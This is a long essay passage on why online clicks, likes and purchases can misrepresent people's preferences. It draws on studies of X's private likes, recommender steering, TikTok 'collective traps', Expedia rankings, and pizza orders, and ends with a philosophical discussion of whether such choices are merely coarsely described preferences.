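On 12 June 2024, X made likes private, so that only a post's author could see who had liked it, though users could still see their own likes. That day X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a chart and announced a "massive increase" in likes. According to Michigan Public, other users suggested that the likes came from bots, or went to pornography or to complaints about the change. Even a real increase in the total wouldn't show that people had been afraid to like controversial posts in particular.

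To test this, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) collected 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it, for *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*. They classed 796 accounts as risky to be seen liking: those of politicians, political influencers, people the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists, and creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The other 249 belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. If worry about an audience had held people back, likes for the risky accounts should have risen compared with likes for the others.

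Likes on the risky accounts rose by an estimated 1% relative to the low-risk accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3% to 4.4%. Chuai and colleagues also compared likes with reposts, which had stayed public, on the risky accounts alone. Relative to reposts, likes fell by 1%, with an interval from −2.5% to 0.5%. Extremists and left-leaning political influencers did gain likes relative to the low-risk accounts, by about 6% and 13%, but neither group gained likes relative to its own reposts. Chuai and colleagues attribute these gains to differences between types of account that were unrelated to privacy. They call the result a true null effect, which is a little too strong because their first interval includes an increase of about 4%.

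They also asked 203 American users of X to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics with public likes and with private likes. For abortion, the average was 35.5 in public and 40.3 in private. The averages for all six controversial topics were 3 to 5 points higher in private, while those for art and for charities that fight hunger hardly changed. The average for pop culture was almost 4 points higher in private, so people may also be a little reluctant to like those posts publicly.

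The same people gave the public and private ratings, so the right test of these increases is whether each person's rating changed. By that test, the increase is statistically significant for every controversial topic. Chuai and colleagues instead play down the increases because the confidence intervals for the public and private averages overlap. The averages rose by 8 to 13%. If actual likes had risen as much, the study of posts should have detected it.

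Part of the explanation may be that people often don't do what they say they would. Also, 46.5% of those surveyed first heard of the change from the survey itself. Lack of awareness can't fully explain the result, though, because it was the same when Chuai and colleagues looked at a period four months later. The users with the most to hide may already have found other ways to hide their likes. Some have a second account under another name, and paying subscribers had been able to hide their likes since the previous September. The change didn't help users who worry about what a post's author thinks, because authors still see who likes their posts.

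Chuai and colleagues had only the total likes for each post, so, as in the Pakistani experiment, they could measure only the audience's net effect. Some people like a politician's posts because they want others to notice. If they stopped when likes became private, that could have offset new likes from timid users.

### Clicking to change what comes next

A user can also treat her click as an instruction to the recommender. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, model the difference between a naive user, who cares only about the item in front of her, and a strategic user, who also considers what she will see next. A platform shows the user T items, one after another. She responds to each item Z with some behaviour B, such as watching, skipping or liking, and gets a payoff U(Z, B). The naive user responds to every item so as to

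maximise U(Z, B).

The strategic user chooses a policy, a rule for responding to whatever comes up, so as to

maximise the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T).

Her responses affect this sum through her payoff from the current item and, if she is right about how the algorithm works, through which items come later. If there is only one item, the two users behave the same way.

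Their example is a user who comes across a cat video. She would enjoy it, but thinks that if she watches it, the platform will show her nothing but cats. Suppose the video is worth 3 to her now and skipping it is worth 0. Each later item is worth 1 if it is another cat video and 2 if it comes from her usual mixed feed. With n items still to come,

watching is worth 3 + n

skipping is worth 2n.

She watches the cat video if fewer than three items remain and skips it if more than three do. With ten remaining, skipping is worth 20 and watching is worth 13. An observer would conclude that she doesn't like cat videos, but she would have enjoyed this one and skipped it to keep the rest of her evening's feed from getting worse.

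Her behavior also depends on which signals she thinks the platform uses. If she believes it counts likes but ignores watching time, she can watch the cat video without liking it, for a total of 3 + 20 = 23. Two people with identical tastes can therefore leave different records because they believe different things about the algorithm.

The example also shows that steering takes foresight. Someone who looks only two items ahead will watch the cat video and end up with a feed full of cats. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines this problem for users with the two "minds" that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. In its model, users who plan far enough ahead can align the algorithm with their real interests. For users who don't, the algorithm's objective prevails.

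### An experiment with a music player

To test whether people steer their recommendations, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever the participant did, so differences in behaviour could not be due to a better or worse selection.

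The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no information about the algorithm.

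Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. The ratio is about 1.8, though Cen and colleagues also give it as 1.9. The group given no information fell in between. Participants who expected recommendations also liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Those expecting recommendations spent less time on each song, as if they were giving up some enjoyment to tell the algorithm more.

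Participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who hears that likes matter may press the like button to be helpful, even if she doesn't care what the feed recommends to her.

Cen and colleagues reply that each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, so participants would have struggled to guess that the researchers were comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. Participants also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned. Those who heard about listening time used three fewer likes and dislikes than the group given no information, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls. Responses to the promise of recommendations also differed by age, with people under 35 mainly skipping more and older people mainly using more likes and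 dislikes. It isn't clear why age would make this difference if everyone had been trying to please the researchers.

These replies are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the information about the algorithm. A helpful participant who hears that listening time matters may well conclude that likes don't, and stop using them. If people had responded to the information to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly than the rest. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. They suggest that people already firmly believe that likes matter most, and use them more whenever they want good recommendations.

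The experiment also doesn't establish that participants pressed "like" on songs they disliked. They could have sincerely liked all the songs they marked, 11.7 on average, and simply not bothered to press the button as often in the other condition. The experiment does show that the number of likes depends on what users believe about the algorithm. This can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms by counting likes, since users may press the button more often to correct a bad feed.

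In their written answers, participants gave clearer examples of likes that didn't match their taste. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another liked certain songs but didn't give them a thumbs-up, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts so that a friend's taste or a moment's curiosity wouldn't affect their recommendations.

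About 47% of participants described steering on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Their question also gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to report it.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, predicts that most users won't behave strategically, partly because people have little ability to work out how to influence a recommender. Both views could be partly right, since steering can be occasional and require no calculation. A person might skip a cat video once a week because the last one led to twenty more, and otherwise click without thinking about the effect on their feed. In the music player study, people responded when someone explained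 the algorithm to them. It remains unclear how much ordinary clicking is steering, and Cen and colleagues call for field experiments to measure it.

### Why unusual tastes are harder to convey

Steering can burden some users more than others. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model a platform that learns about new users from what they first consume, and users who choose with their later recommendations in mind. They conclude that users exaggerate how much they differ from people with other tastes. Members of a minority may avoid popular things they like, for fear of losing access to less popular things they like more.

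Suppose that 10% of a music site's new listeners are jazz fans and the rest want pop. The site first plays everyone a hit, which 90% of the pop listeners and 60% of the jazz fans would play to the end. If a listener plays it, the site's estimate that she is a jazz fan falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%.

If she skips it, the estimate rises to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31%.

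A jazz fan who enjoys the hit therefore has a reason to skip it. If every jazz fan skips it and the site adjusts, a skip raises the estimate to 53%, while anyone who plays the hit looks certain to be a pop listener. A jazz fan now has even more reason to skip. Pop listeners face no such conflict, because they enjoy the hit and playing it gets them more pop.

The site identifies jazz fans more accurately but wrongly infers that they dislike hits. Haupt and colleagues suggest that a platform could tell users it won't base recommendations on content almost everyone likes. If they believe the platform, jazz fans could then enjoy the hit without worrying about how it will affect their recommendations.

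### Clicking on behalf of other people

Some people click to change what others see. This can work because most recommenders look for patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that", as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts partly to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

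Fedorova and colleagues also model when such campaigns work. Their recommender has limited information, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. If a small group wants something very different from the majority, its pattern may be too weak to keep, and the recommender then offers its members whatever is popular. Members of the majority can help by giving an item that the small group likes a higher rating than they privately think it deserves. They have to raise the rating enough for the recommender to pick up the pattern, but not so much that it treats them as members of the small group.

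The researchers tried this with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They trained a recommender on records altered so that 80% of readers with mainstream tastes had added niche books and authors to their histories. Recommendations for niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy barely fell. But the histories of those mainstream readers would have included books they had added for other people's benefit.

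### Staying because everyone else stays

An instrumental choice can also explain why someone uses a platform at all. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied students who use TikTok and Instagram but would prefer them not to exist. As in the Pakistani experiment, which Bursztyn also worked on, the researchers used money to find out what people wanted.

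They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later draw an offer at random, which a student would get only if her answer implied that she would accept it. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, and students could say that they would pay for this. The table gives the averages for current users from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

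| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask the other participants to deactivate too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| The student and all the other participants | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would be $55 worse off if she left alone but $24 better off if everyone left. Being off TikTok is therefore $79 worse for her when the others are still on it than when everyone is off. She stays in large part to avoid being left out. Among users who wanted the platform gone but kept using it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

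She isn't falsifying a preference, since she may tell anyone who asks that she wishes the app didn't exist. She is more like the strategic voter, because she can choose whether to use TikTok but not whether everyone else does. A platform can correctly predict that she will be back tomorrow, but her visits don't show that she is glad it exists.

The trap's size is less certain than its existence. When the question was about money, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on the platform and 57% preferred a world without it. The sample contained only college students, and the deactivation covered only participants at their own university, so they would still have missed posts from friends elsewhere.

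A proposed American ban on TikTok provides further evidence that an app's value depends on where other people are. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people would value other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if only they left.

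## Online shopping: rankings, embarrassing purchases, gifts and one-off needs

The students who used TikTok had to imagine how much money would make up for leaving it, whereas shoppers compare things with money whenever they buy something. A click takes a few seconds, so people click on things they barely care about, but someone who pays £30 for a kettle gives up whatever else she could have bought with the money. Her purchase is good evidence that she prefers the kettle to the £30, but weaker evidence that she likes it better than the one next to it or wants it for herself.

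### What a shop records and what a payment adds

In a compliance report under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Amazon (2026) lists the data it uses to personalise its online shop, including customers' page views, searches, baskets, orders, returns and wish lists. If customers consent, Amazon also uses what they watch and read on its other services. It then predicts which kinds of products a customer hasn't tried but might want to see.

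A page view may show only curiosity, and some people put things in a basket to find out the delivery charge. A purchase shows more, but how much more depends on the prices of the alternatives, as it did with the baskets of apples and pears. Suppose a shopper looks at kettle A for £30 and kettle B for £25, and buys A. If v(A) and v(B) are the most she would pay for each, then

v(A) ≥ 30 and v(A) − v(B) ≥ 5.

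If both kettles cost £30, the second condition is only v(A) ≥ v(B), so she could be indifferent between them. Paying £30 is evidence that she wanted a kettle, but only paying £5 more than the other kettle cost is evidence that she strictly preferred this one.

Whether a shopper keeps or returns a purchase gives the shop more evidence about her preferences. Suppose she buys a kettle for £30 and would pay £8 to avoid repacking it and taking it to the post office. She will keep it as long as it is worth at least £22 to her, so keeping it shows less about how much she values it than buying it did. Returning it shows that it is now worth less than £22 to her, but not why. She may dislike it, or she may have bought it for a friend who already had one.

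Payment doesn't remove any of the three problems. The shopper could have paid £30 for one of two kettles she found equally good, for the kettle her mother-in-law recommended while watching her shop, or for a kettle for her son's student flat.

### Hotels in random order

Shops usually put the products they expect to sell best at the top of a list, so it is hard to tell whether people choose those products for their quality or their position. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses an experiment by the travel site Expedia that separated the two. Over eight months in 2012 and 2013, Expedia showed some customers its usual ranking of hotels and others a random one. The data cover 166,036 searches, 31% of which showed hotels in random order.

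On the random lists, hotels in the top five places got clicks about 6.2 percentage points more often than similar hotels in 21st place or lower. For hotels in places 16 to 20, the advantage was 0.8 points. These are large differences, because the average hotel on a random list got a click about 4% of the time.

Once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks on the random lists led to a booking. Ursu estimates almost no difference in this rate between the top five positions and the lowest positions, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way.

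Hotels at the top still got more bookings, because more people opened their pages. A site that ranks hotels by total bookings will therefore overrate the ones it put on top. Bookings per click are a better guide, but people who scroll down to the 25th hotel may be more eager to book than people who click on the first, and this could hide a small effect of position.

Expedia also left out searches in which nobody clicked and searches in which people sorted or filtered the list. It included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking, so the 7% is not its normal booking rate.

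Ursu also looked at why people click near the top. Expedia often used the fifth place in the list for an advertisement offering an unnamed hotel at a discount, which moved the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the page. People clicked on hotels less when an advertisement had moved them down. Ursu concludes that people click near the top to save effort, not because they expect the hotels there to be better. The advertisement may also have drawn attention away from the hotel below it. Even if Ursu is right, a click near the top doesn't show that people were indifferent, because some may never have looked at the lower hotels, as with search results.

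Ursu estimates that one place in the list is worth $2.64 on average, or $1.92 in the later journal version of *The Power of Rankings*. The average room cost $160 a night, so a single place should mostly matter to people who are nearly indifferent between two neighbouring hotels. But if the effect is the same throughout the list, 20 places are worth $38 to $53, which could outweigh a real preference.

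### Near-identical products and sponsored places

A search for a phone cable may bring up dozens with the same specifications and almost the same price. A shopper who doesn't care which one she gets will probably pick one near the top of the results. Sellers know this, and many pay for a better position.

Ursu describes how hotels on travel sites bid for sponsored places next to searches for particular destinations and dates. Hotels pay for each click, and the site chooses a winner using both the bids and its own score for each hotel's relevance. A sponsored place therefore isn't always a sign of a poor product, but it depends partly on how much the seller bid.

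A shopper may buy a sponsored cable because looking further down the page is too much trouble, even though an identical one there costs £2 less. The shop would be wrong to infer that she thinks the sponsored cable is better.

Sponsored places can also affect the unpaid part of the list. Travel sites rank hotels partly by past clicks and purchases. If a shop ranked cables the same way, a seller could advertise for a month and keep a high position after the advertisement ended. The shop can avoid this by leaving out sales from sponsored places or correcting for position, as a content feed can. An outside researcher may not be able to do either. Expedia's data, for example, include sponsored hotels without identifying them.

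Unlike a free video site, a shop can run the small-improvement test by taking a few pence off the cable listed lower down. People who still buy the sponsored cable may prefer it, or they may not have scrolled far enough to see the discount.

### Ordering pizza without talking to anyone

Online shops also remove the person behind the counter. Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, studied whether this changes what people buy. They used records of 160,168 orders from a pizza restaurant that took orders by phone and at the counter, then added a website in January 2009. The website was laid out much like the paper menu and had no recommendations, reviews or search box.

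People who order online may have different tastes from people who phone, so the researchers compared online and phone orders from the same household. They concentrated on households that had ordered at least ten times, with orders both before and after the website opened. The average item in an online order came with about 14% more instructions, such as a request for pepperoni on one half. It also had 3% more calories, about 50 on top of roughly 1,700. Online orders were 3.3 percentage points more likely to include a double topping.

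Goldfarb and colleagues think that customers on the phone were afraid of seeming greedy or fussy. If so, someone who wanted double bacon but asked for a single portion was falsifying her preference, because the employee would think she wanted a single portion.

Ease of ordering doesn't seem to explain why people made more complicated orders on the website. "Double bacon" is easy to say on the phone, yet orders for double and triple bacon rose more than ten times as much as those for double and triple vegetables. Households that had made the most complicated phone orders would have gained most from an easier way to order, but they were no more likely to move to the website. Discovering new options on the website doesn't seem to explain the change either, because people would have kept ordering them when they next phoned. Instead, they went back to simpler items with fewer calories.

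Customers in the pizza study chose whether to phone or order online, a weakness that these checks don't remove. The same household might phone for a quick dinner and use the website for a party. The differences disappeared in orders of six or more items, which probably came from groups, but remained in single-item orders. The main estimates also depend on at most 700 households, because only that many ordered both before the website existed and later through it.

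Goldfarb and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which the retailer, not its customers, decided whether they had to speak to a clerk. In the early 1990s, Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, Systembolaget, matched 14 towns in seven pairs and randomly chose one shop in each pair to change from counter service to self-service. Prices stayed the same. In the self-service shops, the share of sales from products with hard-to-pronounce names rose by 8.4%, from about 20% to just under 22%. The increase came from less popular products, whose names customers were less likely to know how to pronounce.

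Some of these customers may have been embarrassed by their pronunciation and asked for a wine they liked less. Others may have worried that the clerk would bring the wrong bottle, which is not a case of hiding a preference. Self-service also let people browse. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that neither study proves embarrassment was the cause, but it is a plausible explanation for both results.

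Even if people order differently online because they are less embarrassed, an online order isn't always a better guide to what they want. A customer on a diet may be glad that she has to say "double bacon" aloud, because it helps her resist. On the website she may give in to the sort of impulse that Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to system 1. Impulse is less likely to explain why people asked for pepperoni on only half of a pizza.

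### When the audience comes back

A clerk can react to an order while the customer is still deciding what to ask for. An online shop also records the order, but usually nobody reacts to it. The person in the example who gives up option A when too many people might see her is less likely to be seen if she shops online. Online orders should therefore be less distorted by embarrassment than orders placed with a clerk, though the pizza study suggests that the difference may be small for ordinary purchases.

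Sharing an account can reverse this. Suppose a man who shares an account with his wife wants a book about divorce. She might see the order or find similar books on the homepage, so he might buy it from a stranger in a bookshop, where he has more privacy. The online shop would have no record of his interest. It might instead record a gardening book that he ordered the same evening for his wife to find.

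Shared accounts also cause a simpler mistake. If one person in a household buys fishing tackle and another buys poetry, the shop may conclude that it has one customer who likes both. The shop is mistaken only about who made each choice, since neither person falsified a preference. The pizza restaurant had the same problem because it recorded orders by household.

Shoppers may also misstate their preferences in wish lists and reviews when other people can see them. If relatives can see a woman's wish list, she may add a serious novel and leave off the romance she would rather read. Amazon uses wish lists to choose recommendations, so she may then see more serious novels. Someone who gives a friend's dull book five stars under her own name is doing the same thing as the employee who likes his manager's posts. If she bought the book so that she could tell her friend she had, her purchase may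 be no better evidence of her taste than her review.

### A gift, a toilet seat and a textbook

Many recommendations start from a product instead of a person. The shop looks at what else the buyers of that product tend to buy, which engineers call item-to-item recommendation. A simple score for a possible recommendation B, known as lift, is

lift = P(buys B | bought A) / P(buys B).

If 4% of people who buy a tent also buy a camping stove, compared with 0.2% of all customers, the stove has a lift of 20. Real systems use more information, but lift is enough to show how instrumental purchases can distort their results.

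Suppose a woman buys a dinosaur kit for her nephew's eighth birthday. The shop infers that she is interested in dinosaurs and recommends fossils and dinosaur books, which other buyers of the kit also bought. It may also infer that she has a child. But she chose the kit because she thought her nephew would like it, so her purchase is better evidence of his taste than of hers.

She can correct the mistake herself. Amazon's help page *Improve Your Recommendations* explains how to exclude gifts and other purchases by switching off "Use this item for recommendations". Looking at toys can have the same effect as buying them, so Popular Science advises people to remove from their browsing history any Lego they looked at for children's presents.

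If she does nothing, her later behaviour may still correct the shop's mistake. She will probably ignore toys for most of the year, then buy something for a nine-year-old in the same week as before. A shop that noticed only that she had stopped looking at toys would stop recommending them, even though she will want ideas before the next birthday. The exclusion switch has the same drawback, because it removes useful information about the birthday along with the mistaken inference about her taste. Amazon tells sellers that it now uses generative AI to make recommendations more specific, such as "Gift boxes in time for Mother's Day". Recommendations for an occasion suit her better, because she doesn't have to like the product herself.

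Now suppose a man buys a toilet seat because his old one has cracked. The shop infers that he is interested in toilet seats and recommends more of them. This seems absurd, but he may really be more likely than other customers to buy one. Say that one customer in 10,000 buys a toilet seat in a normal week. Among people who bought one the week before, one in 200 buys another, because the first didn't fit or the house has a second bathroom. Another toilet seat then has a lift of

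(1/200) / (1/10,000) = 50,

which is higher than the stove's. Yet 199 out of 200 people who see the recommendation have no use for it.

If the man keeps the seat and stops looking at others, the shop can infer that he no longer needs one, but if he returns it, he probably still does. A return normally suggests the opposite, since someone who sends back a novel is unlikely to want another like it.

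The shop can also avoid the mistake by checking how often people buy the same product again. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), which studies recommendations for repeat purchases, uses this signal, along with how many times a customer has bought an item and how many days have passed since the last purchase. These signals would easily distinguish toilet seats from coffee.

A shop might do better to suggest a product that goes with the one he bought. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes software that predicts what customers will search for after a purchase. Its instructions tell a language model to consider products that complement the purchase or come from the same brand, but they also mention alternative styles within a category. Suggesting other styles could be a good idea for someone who has just bought a dress, but it would lead to more toilet seats for the man who has just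 bought one.

A mistaken inference from a required textbook is harder to correct. A student buys an introduction to statistics because her psychology degree requires a course in it. The shop infers that she is interested in statistics and recommends a more advanced book, which other buyers bought for their second course. In its compliance report, Amazon gives the example of using a customer's past purchases and reading history to estimate how likely she is to buy a book. But the student's reading history could strengthen the mistake, because she may read every chapter before the exam.

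As with the student who watched the lecture, the shop will learn more when the course ends. The customer may then buy a textbook for a different required course, or a popular book about probability during the holidays.

A shop can avoid concluding too much even before any of this later behaviour occurs. *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (2026) instructs a language model to keep its conclusion "local" when a customer's history contains little evidence, and not to infer stable preferences or recurring needs. For the student, a local conclusion would be that she recently needed an introductory statistics book. The instruction is sensible, though a model may not always follow it.

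### What retailers' controls leave out

A customer can use the same switch to exclude a present, a textbook or a book she is embarrassed to own. The switch signals that the shop should ignore the purchase, but not why. The shop therefore can't learn from it that she will need another present next year, or that she would happily read more books like the embarrassing one if nobody could see them.

Customers also have to find the switch and remember to use it. Amazon offers another control that turns off all recommendations based on profiling. It says it deletes the profiles behind these recommendations within 13 months, but it may keep the purchase records for longer. The public version of its report omits the number of customers who have turned these recommendations off.

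Another Amazon help page, *Remove Titles from Your Recommendations*, describes how to remove a single recommended item. This is useful if the customer dislikes one book. But if the recommendations are based on a wrong guess about why she bought the statistics textbook, she may have to remove one statistics book after another.

### Whether a shop only needs to predict purchases

A shopkeeper might not care why people buy things as long as he can predict what they will buy. Researchers sometimes treat the problem the same way. *RecRM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for recommendation software, includes a task in which a model receives a customer's profile and a product and must predict, with only a "yes" or "no", whether the customer will buy it.

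For some decisions, the shopkeeper can rely on what customers buy without knowing why they buy it. To decide how many tins of soup to order, he needs to know how many he will sell, not whether customers prefer the tins on the left. If a customer buys the same coffee every month, he can have it ready without knowing whether she drinks it herself or takes it to the office. With enough data, he can also predict some changes in what people buy. If few people who buy an introductory statistics book in September buy another in the spring, he can stop recommending such books to those customers without knowing anything about degree requirements.

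But a shop can predict a purchase without knowing whether a recommendation would cause it. Suppose the customer has a 90% chance of buying coffee this month whether or not the shop recommends it, while recommending filter papers would raise her chance of buying them from 2% to 7%. She is much more likely to buy coffee, but recommending it wouldn't increase sales. Recommending filter papers to 100 customers like her would sell about five more packs. To choose well, the shop has to know what she would do without the recommendation. It can find out with an experiment, or make a better guess if it knows why she buys coffee.

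Predictions can also fail when the shop changes how it displays its products. Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. When hotels were listed in random order, a higher position didn't make people who opened a hotel's page more likely to book it. The hotels that Expedia usually put on top got more bookings per click because they suited customers better. An analyst who had only the data from the usual ranking might wrongly predict that moving a hotel up the list would increase its bookings per click.

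Understanding what customers want can be profitable. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combined data from about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments, and found that ranking hotels by their estimated value to customers can significantly increase a site's revenue. In Ursu's simulation of a similar ranking for Expedia, bookings rose by at least 2.55% and revenue by up to 4.59%.

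Customers gained much more. Their estimated benefit almost doubled, rising by an average of $28.69, or about 21% of the price they paid. At least 40% of that gain came from searching with less effort. Comparing the two rankings by bookings alone would show a small improvement and miss most of what customers gained.

These figures come from a model that estimates how much people value hotels from their clicks and bookings, so instrumental choices can distort its estimates. Suppose a woman always books the same business hotel because her employer pays only for that chain. The model would infer that she values the chain highly, and a site that ranked hotels for each customer in this way might put the chain at the top of her list when she is looking for somewhere to take her children in August.

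## Are these real divergences, or preferences described too coarsely?

Some of these choices may only seem to diverge from preferences because we have described the options too coarsely. The woman who always books the business hotel would rather stay there at her employer's expense than pay for a nicer room herself, so she arguably gets what she prefers. Someone could say the same about the student who puts on a rock band at parties to impress her friends, or the one who watches a dull lecture to pass an exam.

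We can call this the redescription argument:

1. An option includes everything about it that the chooser cares about, including who will see her take it and what will follow.
2. When we describe options this fully, people who falsify their preferences and people who choose instrumentally take the option they most prefer.
3. Therefore, their choices do not diverge from their preferences.

The argument is partly right, because a choice can reveal a preference between options when they are described with their consequences. But its defenders have to say what a description may include, because some descriptions would make any choice match a preference.

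### The polite guest

The standard example comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest can have an apple, which is the last piece of fruit in the basket, or nothing. She would like the apple but politely takes nothing. If the basket also contains an orange, she takes the apple:

C({apple, nothing}) = {nothing}

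C({apple, orange, nothing}) = {apple}.

(In Sen's own version, the basket contains a second apple instead of an orange.) These choices violate the weak axiom, so no single ranking of the apple, the orange and nothing explains both. A defender of redescription replies that taking the last piece of fruit is a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange. The guest's ranking is then

apple, leaving an orange ≻ nothing ≻ last apple

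and both choices follow from it.

Sen instead argued that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices don't show which redescription is right. She might think it wrong to take the last apple, hope that her host will eat it, or fear looking greedy. Only the last motive concerns her reputation. She is falsifying her preference if she refuses the apple so that her host will think she doesn't want it, but "the last apple" describes her option equally well in all three cases.

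### If every difference counts

Suppose we ask someone to choose one drink from each menu that contains at least two of tea, coffee and water. There are three menus of two drinks and one of three, so her choices can form 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns. Only six fit a strict ranking, one for each possible order of the drinks. Any of the other 18 would be evidence that she has no such ranking.

Now suppose we may count "tea when the alternative is coffee" as a different option from "tea when the alternatives are coffee and water". Then no option appears on more than one menu, and each of the 24 patterns fits some ranking. Any choice she could make is consistent with the claim that she takes what she most prefers, so the claim predicts nothing. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this worry back to early decision theorists.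 Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, after such a redescription, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

The philosopher John Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if the difference between them could make it rational to prefer one. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home makes him look like a coward when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is visiting Rome. Broome's principle lets him count these as two different ways of staying at home only if looking like a coward in one and not the other is a rational ground for preferring one of them. The fact that "mountaineering" is a longer word than "Rome" would not be a rational ground.

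Falsifiers and instrumental choosers pass this test easily. It can be rational to care whether friends will laugh at one's music or whether one will pass an exam, so the description may include these features. The first premise of the redescription argument is therefore acceptable within Broome's limits.

An observer still has to find out which features matter to the person he is watching. The philosopher James Dreier objects to Broome that a reason that would make someone's choices rational may not be the reason she had. Maurice might not care about looking like a coward, and might not have noticed that his preferences form a cycle, so Dreier would ask him. Baccelli and Mongin therefore prefer a different principle, on which two outcomes are different if and only if the person prefers one to the other. They would use Broome's principle only when asking is impractical or unnecessary. But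 if the observer has to know someone's preferences before he can describe her options, he cannot use redescription to discover those preferences from her choices.

### Applying a description consistently

Redescribing the options can yield predictions if each feature counts in the same way wherever it occurs. If the guest cares about leaving some fruit for others, she should also refuse the last orange, and she should take the apple when a pear remains. If she does neither, the explanation is wrong. Labelling each option with its whole menu yields no such predictions.

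Baccelli and Mongin use a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953 to show that consistency can be hard to achieve. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered balls. In the first choice, she chooses between 100 million francs whatever the ball and a gamble that pays 500 million on balls 1 to 10, nothing on ball 11 and 100 million on the rest. The second choice is the same except that balls 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and try for the 500 million in the second. This violates a principle of decision theory that changing a prize both options share should not affect which one she prefers.

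A common defence of the principle, that winning nothing on ball 11 would cause regret in the first choice but not in the second, fails if regret depends on what the other option would have paid on the same ball. In both choices, the gambler misses out on 100 million on ball 11, and the cautious player misses out on an extra 400 million on each of balls 1 to 10. Regret of this kind is therefore identical in both choices and cannot explain the switch. The defence seemed to work only because it added regret to one outcome and not to the others. Disappointment can explain the switch, because it compares the prize with what other balls would have paid, but then the shared prizes matter and the principle is false.

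Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, offer an alternative that leaves the options as they are. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. The person chooses the best remaining option. The polite guest's norm contains only one pair, which forbids the apple on the menu {apple, nothing}, so she can rank apple ≻ orange ≻ nothing on every menu. When she refuses the last apple, an observer who knows the norm learns nothing about whether she wanted it, because taking nothing was the only permitted option.

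This approach suits preference falsification better, because it separates what the guest wants from the pressure on her. But its norms are absolute, so it can't account for a devoted fan who likes a song enough to put up with her friends' contempt. Bossert and Suzumura also allow any norm that leaves at least one option on each menu, which means an observer could explain any pattern of choices by supposing that a norm forbade whatever the person didn't take. So the observer needs separate evidence that the norm exists, such as how other guests behave.

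### When people care what their choices reveal

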